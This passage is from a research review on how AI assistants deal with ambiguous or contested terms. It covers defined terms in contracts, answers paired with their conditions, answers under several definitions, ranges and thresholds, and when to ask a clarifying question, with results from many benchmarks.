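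| Exchange documentation | GPT-5.6-terra | 77.0% | 85.2% |
| Exchange documentation | GPT-6-astra | 83.1% | 86.5% |

Only GPT-5.6-terra answered these 1,500 contract questions. Giving it the definition corrected 163 of its 320 errors but turned 83 correct answers into wrong ones. Some contract definitions refer to other parts of the document, and one question depended on a redacted exhibit. Wu and Xiao drew equal numbers of questions from five levels of difficulty, so hard ones are overrepresented. They estimate that without definitions the model would get 13.2% of the full collection of 6,529 questions wrong, rather than the 21.3% it got wrong in this sample. On a separate set of 671 contract questions they built around particular definitions, providing the contract's wording raised accuracy from 77.2% to 98.2%.

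These figures don't show how often such mistakes happen in ordinary use. Models wrote most of the questions and the answer key, and some of the questions are faulty. One of the authors reviewed 27 questions, mostly ones that two checking models had disagreed on, and judged 14 invalid or impossible to settle from the source.

### A model's own definition is a poor substitute

An assistant that can't find the document's definition might write one itself. Wu and Xiao tested this by asking DeepSeek V4 Flash to explain each term in the invented vocabulary without seeing the source. On 761 questions, its accuracy was 69.9% with no definition, 96.6% with the source's definition and 70.8% with its own. Using its own definitions corrected 86 wrong answers but made 79 correct answers wrong.

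Some of the options shared words with the definitions, which made those questions easier. On the 180 questions where a check found no such overlap, accuracy was 61.7% with no definition, 91.1% with the source's definition and 54.4% with the model's own. A model that writes out a definition before answering may still choose the wrong one, but the user can see it. A distributor who reads "Taking 'Trademarks' to mean any of the manufacturer's brand names, you must report it" can reply that the contract has a list.

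### Wrong answers gave little warning

Familiar words with a new meaning caused the most errors. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 44.2% of the questions about them wrong, compared with 25.3% for made-up words and 14.8% for words with their usual meaning. GPT-6-astra's error rates had the same order, at 36.5%, 12.7% and 4.2%. An assistant could look up only the words that caused trouble if the model's answers became less certain when it lacked a definition, but a familiar word, unlike a made-up one, doesn't look as if it needs defining.

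Wu and Xiao then had DeepSeek V4 Flash answer each of the 761 questions ten more times. It had first got 229 of them wrong, and on 93 of those it gave the same wrong answer all ten times. Taking the majority answer still left 142 wrong.

DeepSeek's stated confidence did little to separate its correct answers from its wrong ones. Wu and Xiao measured how often a wrong answer came with lower confidence than a correct one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. DeepSeek scored 0.617 overall and 0.463 on familiar words with new meanings, which is no better than chance. Jev, a model that reports its own confidence, scored 0.636 on contract questions without definitions. It scored 0.868 with definitions, but an assistant would have to look the word up before it could get that improvement.

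### How often a search misses the definition

Many systems search a contract for passages that seem relevant to the question and show the model only those. Wu and Xiao's contract experiments supplied eight passages at a time, and only 29% to 44% of these sets contained the relevant definition. A search for passages about reporting unauthorised use can easily find the reporting clause and miss a definition on another page.

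In a test with 1,200 contract questions, accuracy rose from 82.1% with the passages alone to 88.2% when the system also supplied the definition of every defined term it detected. An assistant should therefore look up such terms even when the answer seems obvious. In a contract, the capital letters make them easy to spot. If it can't find the definition, it can still give a stated-definition answer: "I haven't found how this contract defines 'Trademarks'. In the ordinary sense, yes, you would have to report it." Wu and Xiao didn't let their models search the source, ask for clarification or decline to answer, so their results don't show how many would do any of these unprompted.

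### Pairing each answer with its condition

"When did the US leave the gold standard?" has at least three defensible answers, depending on what "leave" means. The government suspended domestic convertibility in 1933, the legal requirement to hold gold reserves behind the currency ended in 1968, and President Nixon ended international convertibility in 1971. *CondAmbigQA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test in which a model has to give each answer along with the condition that must hold for it to be correct. Each pair is in effect an answer under a stated definition.

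The test has 2,000 questions, which ultimately come from AmbigQA. GPT-4o first removed questions whose answers didn't meaningfully change with the reading. It then drafted conditions and answers from Wikipedia passages, and matched each pair to the passages that supported it. Four doctoral students and two research assistants checked the drafts and sent back those that needed work. They found GPT-4o's output satisfactory without changes in 40% of cases, and in 85% after two more rounds of feedback.

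The tested model receives a question with its passages and has to write conditions, answers and citations. Another language model scores the conditions and the answers from 0 to 1 against the reference versions. The citation score is the share of the tested model's citations that also appear in the reference. A combined score averages all three, with penalties for giving too many or too few answers, especially only one.

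Li and colleagues compared how models answered without conditions, with conditions they found themselves, and with the reference conditions supplied. The table shows the answer scores for five of the eight models and the average for all eight.

| Model | No conditions | Its own conditions | Reference conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| GLM4-plus | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
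| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Average of all eight | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.39 |

Li and colleagues report average gains of 11.75% and a further 7.15%. These are differences on the 0-to-1 scale, so they don't mean the models got 11.75% more questions right. GPT-4o's score more than doubled when it identified conditions first, while Llama's barely changed. The same approach raised GPT-4o's score from 0.374 to 0.471 on 948 questions from a related dataset.

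The reason conditions help is less clear. The reference averages about two answers per question, so a model that replies only "1971" can't match all of it, however good that answer is. Some of the gain may come from giving more answers rather than better ones. GPT-4o's lead also warrants some caution, because GPT-4o drafted the reference used for scoring, although people revised it.

Finding the right condition was difficult even for the best model, GPT-4o, whose conditions scored 0.55 on average. No other model scored much above 0.30. On the gold standard question, Llama described the suspension during the Great Depression but didn't distinguish a temporary suspension from final abandonment. A user who read that condition could easily conclude that the gold standard ended for good in 1933. Li and colleagues expect the method to work less well on subjective questions, where several readings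 stay equally valid whatever the conditions. Some disputes about what counts as a "protest" are of this kind, but adding "leaving out strikes" would still tell the user how the assistant got its number.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company's models should behave, allows a model to ask for clarification, state its assumptions, answer on an informed guess, or combine these when a request is unclear. The model should first try to fill gaps from the context or from trusted sources, then weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. Trivial questions may be better "stated as an assumption that the user can correct". The model should usually attempt an answer unless a mistake would be too serious or the task is too unclear.

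Two similar examples call for different responses. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should list colleges in Rochester, New York, and offer to help if the user meant a different Rochester. Asking which Rochester the user means counts as a violation. But if a user asks who is on the roster of the Giants, the model should ask which team they mean or cover them all, unless it already knows the user is a fan of one. Giving only the San Francisco Giants' roster without knowing this is a violation.

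The bad answer about the Giants names the team, so OpenAI evidently doesn't think that naming an assumption always makes it acceptable. OpenAI doesn't explain why it treats the Rochester answer differently. Perhaps "Rochester" refers to the city in New York more often than "the Giants" refers to any one team. The Rochester answer also mentions that there are other Rochesters, which is step 4 of a stated-definition answer.

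In a third example, the format leaves no room for explanation. A developer asks for code in another programming language and wants only code in return. The model has to assume where the code will run, so it puts that assumption in a code comment. An assistant could likewise put "excluding strikes" in a chart's title to state its definition.

None of these examples involves a contested category. OpenAI's guidance on honesty comes closer, since OpenAI tells models not to deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. The fact that 101 leaves out 12 strikes could well be such information. But a model that never considered strikes hasn't deliberately withheld anything, so the rule doesn't cover every case where a model guesses at a definition without saying so.

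This wording dates from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates in December 2025 and August 2026, and their summaries don't mention this guidance. The notes describe the document as an outline of intended behaviour, which may differ from what models do. For example, the agents in the *Ambig-DS* study hardly ever told users that a choice was an assumption the users could change.

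Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models also relies on judgement. It asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to give balanced information in neutral terms on contested political questions. Neutral terms help with a word like "terrorist", which the assistant can often replace with a description of what the person did, but they help less with "protest", which sounds neutral whether or not the speaker counts strikes as protests.

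### When one default becomes the standard

A definition that is reasonable for one user may cause problems when an assistant gives it to millions. If the assistant excludes strikes from "protest" whenever the user's purpose is unclear, people may come to think that the word excludes them, although nobody argued that it should. Anthropic's constitution mentions the more general risk that consistent mistakes compound because copies of a model make highly correlated choices. OpenAI forbids its models to steer users in pursuit of an agenda, including by "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints", but a default definition can have the same effect without any agenda.

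A shared default also has advantages. Two colleagues who ask the same question will get the same number, and figures from different years will be comparable. Government surveys also benefit from fixed definitions in these ways. But survey designers choose a definition for a known purpose and can defend it, while an assistant's default may just be the one most common in its training data.

Naming the definition protects users who have their own view of what the term means, such as the historian. It probably isn't enough to stop the default definition from spreading, because many users won't react to it. Survey respondents rarely asked what a word meant, even when they had misunderstood it, and a user with no opinion about strikes has no reason to object to a clause like "leaving out strikes". The clause can also disappear as people repeat the number. If a journalist writes "101 protests, excluding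 strikes" and an editor shortens the headline to "101 protests", its readers are no better off than if the assistant had chosen a definition without saying so.

The default could then reinforce itself. Common use is a good reason to adopt a definition, but if people have learned from assistants to leave out strikes, a later assistant that checks common use will find support for a choice that earlier assistants made.

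Naming the definition and its main alternative should help users more than naming the definition alone. It also helps to say whose definition it is. A user who reads "The Crowd Counting Consortium's 2024 rules leave out strikes" learns that this is one organisation's rule. The consortium's 2021 rules included strikes. Choosing a definition at random for each user would spread the alternatives more evenly, but colleagues who compared their figures would again think that somebody had miscounted. Developers could instead publish the defaults their assistants use for words such as "protest" and "terrorism", so that people outside the company could criticise them as they would a judge's interpretation.

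## Answering under several definitions

A multi-definition answer gives the result under each definition worth considering, so the assistant doesn't have to make any of them the default. It should open with a sentence that holds on all of them (one that is supertrue, in Fine's term), because some users will read no further. If a user asks how many protests there were in year 2, the assistant can write:

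> There were between 75 and 113 protests in year 2, depending on what counts as one.
>
> - Large marches, small gatherings and strikes: 113
> - Large marches and small gatherings: 101
> - Large marches and strikes: 87
> - Large marches only: 75

Definitions that lead to the same answer can share a line. The question "Were there more than 100?" needs only two lines, "Yes, if small gatherings count" and "No, if they don't."

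When no verdict holds on every definition, the assistant can start with the facts and leave out the disputed word. Asked "Did protests increase?", it could write that large marches rose from 60 to 75 and small gatherings from 20 to 26, while strikes fell from 30 to 12. It can then add that protests rose unless the definition includes strikes but excludes small gatherings. Likewise, when asked about the finance minister, it can begin with what the gunman did and why, then explain which definitions of terrorism cover it.

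### Long answers meant to cover every reading

*ASQA* (Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early dataset for getting models to cover several readings of a question in one answer. Stelmakh and colleagues argued that people often ask ambiguous questions because they don't know why there might be several answers. France had two rulers in 1830, for example, and a bare list of names leaves out the revolution that replaced one with the other. The researchers took ambiguous questions from AmbigQA, dropped 417 that had more than six readings so that everything could fit into a coherent answer, and had trained annotators write paragraph-long answers to 6,316 of the rest. Each paragraph had to include every correct short answer and explain how the short answers were related.

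To score coverage, they gave the long answer to a second model and had it answer a specific version of the question for each reading. The coverage score, Disambig-F1, is the average word overlap between its replies and the correct short answers. They combined this with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the annotators' own paragraphs:

DR = √(Disambig-F1 × ROUGE-L)

Padding an answer can raise the first score but tends to lower the second. DR multiplies the two scores, so a system gains little by raising one while lowering the other.

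One system returned a Wikipedia passage averaging 197 words. Another used a model to write an answer of about 63 words from the same passage. In a blind comparison on 45 questions, the full passages answered 36.1% of the possible readings of the questions, and the short answers 25.7%. But the short answers scored higher for overall impression, at 41.1 out of 100 compared with 37.8. The researchers judged the answers themselves, so this is weak evidence about ordinary readers, but it suggests that coverage alone doesn't make an answer better.

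### Training a model to pair readings with answers

When a paragraph covers several readings, the user may have to work out which sentence belongs to which reading. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) train a model to label each answer with its reading. For example, in a request for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the budget may apply to both genres or only to thrillers, so the model should give a labelled database query for each reading.

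They use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several responses and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Let *A* be the set of correct answers and *P* the set of answers the model gives. A program matches the two sets one to one in the way that gives the highest total similarity, where sim(*p*, *a*) runs from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect one. For an ambiguous question, the reward is recall, the share of the correct answers that the model found:

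R(recall) = (1/|*A*|) Σ sim(*p*, *a*)

For a clear question, it is precision, the share of the model's answers that are correct:

R(precision) = (1/|*P*|) Σ sim(*p*, *a*)

Both sums run over the matched pairs, so repeating an answer doesn't increase the reward. Suppose the question is how many protests there were in year 2, and the correct answers are 113, 101, 87 and 75. A model that replies 113, 75 and 4 gets two of the four right, for a reward of 0.5. If the question is how many large marches there were, only 75 is correct, and a model that replies 75, 87 and 113 gets a reward of 1/3.

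The model receives no penalty for the wrong answer, 4, in the first case. On ambiguous questions, only the limit of five answers and the habits it learns from clear questions make it less likely to pad the list.

Saparina and Lapata trained Qwen3 4B, a small open-weight model, on two datasets. Abg-CoQA contains questions asked about a passage during a conversation, and Ambrosia contains requests for database queries. The test sets included 123 ambiguous questions from Abg-CoQA and 131 from Ambrosia, as well as clear ones. The table compares reinforcement learning with instructing the same model to list readings, and with training it to imitate correct responses. All figures are percentages.

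| Test | Method | Correct answers found (ambiguous questions) | Ambiguous questions with every answer found | Answers that were correct (clear questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Instructions only | 62.3 | 45.5 | 40.6 |
| Conversation | Imitation | 48.1 | 20.3 | 70.6 |
| Conversation | Reinforcement learning | 78.1 | 61.0 | 40.7 |
| Database | Instructions only | 22.5 | 3.8 | 18.8 |
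| Database | Imitation | 68.5 | 58.8 | 74.7 |
| Database | Reinforcement learning | 82.4 | 74.1 | 74.7 |

Larger models given only instructions didn't close the gap. GPT-5.4 found every answer to 16.0% of the ambiguous database questions at its highest reasoning setting and 8.4% at its lowest. The trained model also did better on AmbiQT, a third dataset it hadn't seen in training. It found every answer to 49.1% of the questions, compared with 9.1% for the imitation model.

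The last column shows the drawback. Only about four in ten of the trained model's answers to clear questions about a passage were correct, partly because it added readings where there was just one. The mix of training questions affects this trade-off. Saparina and Lapata used three ambiguous questions for every clear one. Without that adjustment, the share of ambiguous questions for which the model found every answer fell to 15.5% on the conversation test and 9.2% on the database test, while precision on clear questions rose. They argue that when safety is at stake, giving additional readings is better than silently choosing a wrong one. That is reasonable for a dangerous request, but less so for a clear question about a story.

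Saparina and Lapata also compared the format with clarifying questions. The model asked an open-ended question, a larger model supplied the replies that different users might give, and the first model answered each reply. Even when the trained model both asked and answered, this recovered every correct answer for only 55.3% of the conversation questions and 63.4% of the database questions, lower rates than listing the readings directly achieved. The model sometimes asked about the wrong thing, and the simulated users sometimes left out a plausible reply. But the model hadn't been trained to ask good questions, so the comparison doesn't show how well a model with that training could do.

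Three annotators judged 172 pairs of readings and answers from 60 ambiguous questions. They checked whether each reading fitted its answer, even if the answer was wrong, because users can more easily reject a wrong answer that comes with an explanation. On average, they found that the reading fitted in 90.0% of the conversation pairs and 91.7% of the database pairs. The study didn't measure whether people found the readings useful.

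Saparina and Lapata limit the model to five readings because that covers most of the ambiguous questions in existing datasets. They think a clarifying question may work better when there are more. About 7% of AmbigQA questions have more than five readings, and one has 41.

### Newer models still tend to give one answer

*Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) tested newer models on real databases, using requests that didn't specify how to calculate a figure. This is close to not specifying what to count. Suppose one film costs $6 to rent for two days and another costs $6 for six days. The average rental price per day is $2.00 if we average the two daily prices, but $1.50 if we divide the average price by the average number of days.

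The prompt told the models to state any important assumption and to provide a query for any other reading the request supported. The models could usually calculate each reading when a request specified it. When a request didn't specify a reading and the model could calculate both, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave both 58% of the time, GPT-6 Sol 48%, Claude Haiku 4.5 31% and GPT-6 Luna 15%.

Models gave both readings of a request more often when they worked in separate steps. In a method called Decide-then-Answer, the model first writes out each reading as a complete request. It then answers each in a separate call, and a program merges identical results. On 111 requests that left the choice of reading open, Sonnet gave both readings for 78, compared with 64 when it did everything in one call. GPT-6 Sol improved from 47 to 62. When the wording settled the choice, the first step correctly found nothing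 to list 86–90% of the time. An assistant could handle contested definitions the same way, by writing out the question under each definition before answering any of them.

### Overton pluralism

Some researchers want models to cover the range of reasonable views on a question in one reply. This aim is called *Overton pluralism*, after the Overton window, the range of views that people consider acceptable in public debate. A multi-definition answer is similar, but covers definitions instead of opinions.

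Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turn this aim into a score. If *W* is the set of reasonable views on a question, the coverage of a response is

coverage = (number of views in *W* that the response represents) / (number of views in *W*)

To measure whether models' responses covered different groups' views, the study recruited 1,208 people in the United States and asked each of them three questions from a set of 60, on subjects such as gun control and religion. Participants wrote their own views, voted on other people's statements, and rated from 1 to 5 how well each of eight models' responses represented them. A program grouped people who had voted alike. A response counted as covering a group's view if the group's average rating for it was at least 4.

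The participants held six views on gun control. A response that represented only two of them, the call for stricter laws and one mixed position, would have a coverage of 2/6, or 0.33. About 66% of the participants held one of those two views, so the response would score 0.66 on a second version of the measure that weights views by how common they are.

On the unweighted score, the models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41. Counting a view as covered when any of the eight models represented it raised the score to only 0.69. The models included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old, so current models may score differently.

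A model can raise its coverage by listing every view it can think of, so *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs coverage with validity, the share of the views in a response that people support. Coverage corresponds to recall and validity to precision. If the only defensible definitions of "protest" are A to D, a list of those four scores 1 on both. Adding the mayor's definition E leaves coverage at 1 but lowers validity to 4/5, and it also makes a weak definition look as respectable as the others.

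The analogy with opinions is limited. People who disagree about gun control want the government to do different things, and no calculation will settle what it should do. The historian and the planner can at least agree that the total is 113 under one definition and 75 under the other.

### When a list makes the answer worse

Length is the most obvious drawback. If a user asks for the number of protests in each of ten years, answering under four definitions produces 40 figures. A table can hold them, but a user who wanted one line on a chart must now choose among four.

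Lists can also include readings that nobody would have in mind, or repeat the same reading in different words. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write clarified versions of AmbigQA questions. The model wrote an average of 5.37 versions of each ambiguous question, but only 2.75 remained after those with the same meaning were merged. For clear questions, the average fell from 2.99 to 1.41, still above the one reading they should have. Saparina and Lapata's model gave five readings of the film request, four of which meant the same thing. Comparing the results can reveal such repeats, but it won't catch a reading that no user would want if its answer differs from the others.

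Listing definitions can also be evasive when a plain answer was available. If the question is whether there were more than 50 protests and all four definitions lead to yes, listing them only delays the answer. A survey of five theories of terrorism doesn't answer the theatre owner's question of whether the insurer must pay.

### How readers respond

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether users prefer an answer under several definitions to an answer under one. Saparina and Lapata leave the question of which format users prefer to future work, and Xu and colleagues relied on a simulated user that always recognised the intended reading. The available evidence comes from related tasks.

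Jang and Kim (2026), in *AQuA*, asked people how an assistant should answer unclear questions about photographs, such as "What is this player doing?" about a picture of two players. They expected people to prefer a list when the question could refer to two or three things, and a clarifying question when it could refer to many more. The majority of annotators agreed with listing in 32 of 50 cases of the first kind, and with asking in 32 of 50 of the second. Those figures are modest, given that the instructions had already described listing as the strategy for a small number of possibilities. People often disagreed about cases with three or four possibilities, the number of definitions in the event log.

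People may like long answers without reading them closely. In an 11-person study in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), participants tended to scan longer answers for the relevant parts, but when asked, they said they valued the length and detail. This is a reason to keep each definition short and put it on its own line. Spiegelman and Conrad's survey respondents were also more likely to spend enough time on a definition when it was in bullet points.

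Seeing several answers doesn't seem to damage trust. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025) found that showing people several responses to one question had no statistically significant effect on how trustworthy or reliable they considered the system. In interviews, some people said they compared the responses to check them, and they welcomed disagreement more when they had asked for advice. But those responses differed by chance and had no labels to explain why. A user who sees 113 and 75 with the definitions attached has less reason to suspect a mistake.

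Covering more views might make a model seem less neutral. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their scores with an earlier study of perceived political bias and found that models with higher coverage tended to seem more slanted (a correlation of −0.41). The comparison involved only seven models and 15 questions, so the pattern could easily be due to chance.

People seem able to choose from a short list of descriptions. *Choose, Don't Label* (2026) tested tools that work out what program a user wants. Some users picked from a few described options, and others said what the program should produce for a given input. On tasks with one common data format, picking an option was 44% more accurate and 10 seconds faster. A user who couldn't define "protest" might still recognise "large marches and small gatherings" as what they meant.

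### Ranges and thresholds for vague boundaries

The dispute about strikes suits a list because it has only two sides. A list works less well for the minimum size of a protest, which could be 5 people, 10, or 12, because nothing in the meaning of "protest" favors any of these numbers. The list would have to include dozens of cut-offs or arbitrarily leave most of them out.

The assistant can avoid this problem by giving a range, such as "Leaving out strikes, there were between 75 and 101 protests, depending on how large a gathering must be to count." Raising the minimum size can only remove gatherings, so the total for every possible minimum lies within that range.

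A *threshold answer* gives the point at which the result changes. Suppose the log lists the size of each of the 26 small gatherings, and the 16th largest had 12 people. The assistant can say, "Leaving out strikes, there were more than 90 protests if the minimum size is 12 people or fewer, but not if it is higher." A user who thinks ten people are enough can tell that the answer is yes, and a user who wants at least fifty can tell that it is no, without either having to name an exact minimum.

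Many questions need both a list and a range. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* gives the example of "seniority", which could refer to someone's age, role or date of joining. Once the user picks one, the assistant still needs to know how old or how high-ranking a senior employee must be. When counting protests in the log, the assistant can list both sides of the dispute about strikes and give a range for each: 75 to 101 if strikes are excluded, and 87 to 113 if they are included.

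A range is less suitable for a purely contested category. "Between 75 and 113" is true under all four definitions, but a user might take the midpoint and report 94, which is not the total under any of them. The answer at the start of this section therefore follows the range with a list.

The assistant should also check definitions between the two ends of a range. With strikes excluded, protests rose from 80 to 101 if every gathering counts and from 60 to 75 if none does. But suppose all 20 gatherings in year 1 had at least ten people and only four of the 26 in year 2 did. If a gathering needs at least ten people to count, the total falls from 80 to 79. The assistant should compare the two years at every gathering size in the log before it says that protests increased whatever the minimum.

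## Choosing among the responses

An assistant that can write all four kinds of reply still has to pick one. When a user asks how many protests there were in year 2, a clarifying question takes up the user's time, a list takes longer to read, and a guess may be wrong. Several research groups have tried to measure these drawbacks on one scale, so that an assistant can weigh the risk of a wrong answer against the extra time the user would spend to avoid it.

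### When people ask and when they just answer

*Act or Clarify?* reports two experiments on how people make this choice. In the first, 125 people read stories such as one in which a customer asks a bartender what drinks there are. They could ask what kind of drink the customer wanted, list everything, or mention only the cocktails or only the soft drinks. The bar had either two or four drinks of each kind. Customers were either equally likely to want each kind or almost certain to want one of them.

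With the long menu, uncertainty about the customer made people more likely to ask a question. With the short menu, it made them more likely to list every drink and had no clear effect on asking. Listing eight drinks takes more effort than asking a question, whereas listing four takes hardly any more.

The second experiment used instructions instead of questions. In one scenario, a friend in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets says, "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" The 118 people included in the analysis rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to respond in various ways. Across the scenarios, a little uncertainty raised the ratings for asking by about 20 points, and more uncertainty had no further effect. Ratings for acting without asking kept falling as uncertainty grew. Ratings for asking rose by only about 4 points when a mistake would be serious, such as breaking down the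 wrong door with a sledgehammer. This effect may have been small because the scenarios were imaginary.

### Expected regret

*Expected regret* is how much someone stands to lose, on average, by acting now instead of first finding out everything relevant. For an answer *r*, it is

expected regret(*r*) = Σ *P*(*g*) × [max *U*(*g*, *r′*) − *U*(*g*, *r*)]

The sum is over the goals *g* that the other person might have. For each goal, *P*(*g*) is its probability, *U*(*g*, *r*) is the value of answer *r*, and the maximum is the value of the best available answer *r′*.

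In the bar, the right short answer scores 1, the wrong one scores 0, and the full list scores 1 − δ, where δ is the penalty for its length. Let ε be the chance that the customer wants the less likely kind of drink. The short answer for the more likely kind has an expected regret of ε, and the full list has one of δ. A sensible bartender who doesn't ask will choose the option with the lower expected regret, which is the smaller of ε and δ. It is high only if the bartender is unsure what the customer wants and the list is long.

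The model makes asking more likely as this regret rises:

*P*(ask) = 1 / (1 + exp[−τ(expected regret − *c*)])

Here *c* is the regret at which asking and answering are equally likely, and τ sets how sharply behaviour changes around that point. Fitting the model to the first experiment gave average estimates of 0.18 for *c* and 3.6 for τ. The last two columns of this table follow from those averages.

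| Situation | ε | δ | Regret of the best answer | Chance of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure, long menu | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 62% |
| Unsure, short menu | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 44% |
| Fairly sure, long menu | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 49% |
| Fairly sure, short menu | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 44% |

The model matched how often people asked, and it fitted the data better than versions that ignored the effort a list takes or the uncertainty. It was worse at predicting which answer people gave when they didn't ask. For example, unsure participants favoured whichever kind of drink the story mentioned last, which the model doesn't explain.

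Expected regret is also the upper limit on the value of a clarifying question, because even a perfectly informative reply can only remove the expected loss from the assistant's ignorance.

### Training an assistant with adjustable costs

Berant and colleagues put the costs directly into the assistant's prompt as numbers and train it to respond to them. After a conversation with a simulated user, the assistant receives

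reward = accuracy − α × (number of clarifying questions) − β × (number of words in the answer)

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well the wording of the final answer matches the correct answer for the user's reading. α is the number of points deducted for each question, and β is the number deducted for each word. A driver listening to spoken replies might prefer a short exchange to a long answer, so α would be low and β high. In principle, a question is worthwhile if it raises expected accuracy by more than α, and a list is worthwhile if it raises accuracy by more than β times the number of words it adds.

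The training has five steps:

1. Take a question with several readings. Give the simulated user one of them, and have the assistant and the user hold many conversations at different costs. α is 0, 2 or 20, and β is 0.1, 0.7 or 5. The assistant can ask at most one question before it gives either a single answer or a list, so there are four courses of action.
2. Discard conversations in which the final answer was badly wrong or the simulated user ignored the assistant.
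3. For each pair of costs, average the reward of each course of action across all the readings, and find the best one.
4. Train the assistant on the highest-scoring conversation that took this course, for each reading.
5. Repeat with the newly trained assistant, for three rounds in total.

Step 3 averages scores across the possible meanings so that the assistant isn't rewarded for a lucky guess. An assistant that guesses the men's basketball team will get an excellent score if the simulated user means that team, but the average also includes its score when the user means the other team. In a one-round trial on AmbigQA, leaving out this averaging lowered the reward on ambiguous questions from 2.0 to −11.5.

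Berant and colleagues tested the method on AmbigQA and on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial documents that the assistant can see and the user can't. The next table gives the rewards for Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model, averaged over all the costs.

| Method | AmbigQA, ambiguous | AmbigQA, clear | PACIFIC, ambiguous | PACIFIC, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs in the prompt, no training | −34.5 | −15.0 | 11.5 | 42.4 |
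| The same, with reasoning before each reply | −20.1 | −5.0 | 33.0 | 52.1 |
| Always answer directly | 1.3 | 26.7 | 42.4 | 56.9 |
| Always ask | −9.6 | 8.9 | 45.5 | 46.9 |
| Always list | −46.5 | −25.4 | −21.4 | −4.0 |
| Training on direct answers only | 3.6 | 31.0 | 13.6 | 41.8 |
| Full training | 6.6 | 31.4 | 54.3 | 65.7 |
| Best course of action in hindsight | 15.8 | 42.1 | 65.2 | 71.0 |

Listing does so badly partly because the highest β deducts 5 points per word. At that rate, a 20-word answer loses 100 points, as many as a perfect answer earns.

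On AmbigQA, full training was only slightly better than training on direct answers. Gemma often lacked the facts, and its accuracy on ambiguous questions was about 20 out of 100. Finding out which Louisville team the user means doesn't help if the model lacks the championship count for either team. The gain was much larger on PACIFIC, where the answers are in the documents. An assistant with a complete event log similarly has the facts available.

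As the penalty for asking a question (α) rose from 0 to 20 on AmbigQA, the share of conversations in which the trained model asked one fell from 55% to 18%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the penalties in its prompt but no special training, asked more often as α rose (24% to 50%). Gemini 3 Flash asked less often (34% to 22%), but it still listed several readings in 58% of conversations when the penalty per word was highest.

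The trained model was much less precise about individual questions. For some AmbigQA questions, raising β from 0.1 to 5 changed whether a list was the best reply. The model made the right change in only 9% of those cases.

This reward also gives an assistant no reason to state its definition. The conversation ends with its first answer, so a simulated user who wanted the women's total can't object on seeing "the men's team", and including that label makes the answer longer without increasing the reward.

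### Estimating what a question is worth

An assistant can also estimate the value of a question before asking it, without any special training. In the method of Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, the model writes down what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. It then imagines the replies to several questions and calculates

net value of a question = expected value of acting after the reply − expected value of acting now − cost of the question

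The method is to ask the question with the highest net value, or to act if no question has a net value above zero. It accounts for stakes through the value of a correct result. In the experiments, identifying an animal in a guessing game was worth 1 and diagnosing a patient's disease was worth 10, so a question that was not worth asking in the game could still be worth asking the patient.

The method matched or beat the best alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions, even though Dong, Hu and colleagues had tuned those alternatives to each condition. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.05 per question, it scored 5.01 and the best alternative scored 3.65. But with a penalty of 0.20 it scored −0.96, while asking no questions would have scored 0. The model's estimates of how much its questions would help must have been too high. Its probabilities were also less reliable for diseases than for animals,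 which is worrying because the stakes were higher for diseases.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, add the possibility that the user will correct a wrong answer. Their method, REVOIR, compares two values at each turn:

value of asking = expected value of answering after the reply − cost of the question and reply

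value of answering now = expected value of the answer + expected gain from a correction − expected cost of the correction

They tested it on questions from CondAmbigQA. In one version, the assistant's first answer ended the conversation. In the other, a simulated user could reject the answer and explain what was wrong. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, with answers scored from 0 to 1. REVOIR doesn't penalize messages within a word budget, so a larger budget lets it ask more questions.

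| Method | Questions (first answer final) | Score | Questions + corrections (corrections allowed) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once, no interaction | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Ask until fairly certain | 3.9 | 0.52 | 9.9 + 2.0 | 0.54 |
| Reason, then ask or answer | 3.8 | 0.54 | 4.5 + 0.6 | 0.57 |
| REVOIR, smallest budget | 1.9 | 0.54 | 1.0 + 1.2 | 0.56 |
| REVOIR, largest budget | 5.6 | 0.55 | 2.6 + 1.3 | 0.56 |

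The interactive methods differ little in answer quality and much more in how often they involve the user. When users could correct it, REVOIR with the largest budget asked fewer than half as many questions, while the two rival methods asked more.

This result favours stated-definition answers, since it can take less effort to answer and let the user object than to ask first. But this only works if the user notices that something is wrong. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had people read some of the conversations and judge whether the last answer would have satisfied them. Of the 18 answers that the simulated user had rejected, people rejected only 8. Most of the others looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the simulated user was supposed to have meant.

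REVOIR was also tested on household tasks, such as making an omelette for someone with unstated preferences, like one for non-dairy milk. When the prompt included other people's preferences as examples, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences. A model trained specifically for the task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50%.

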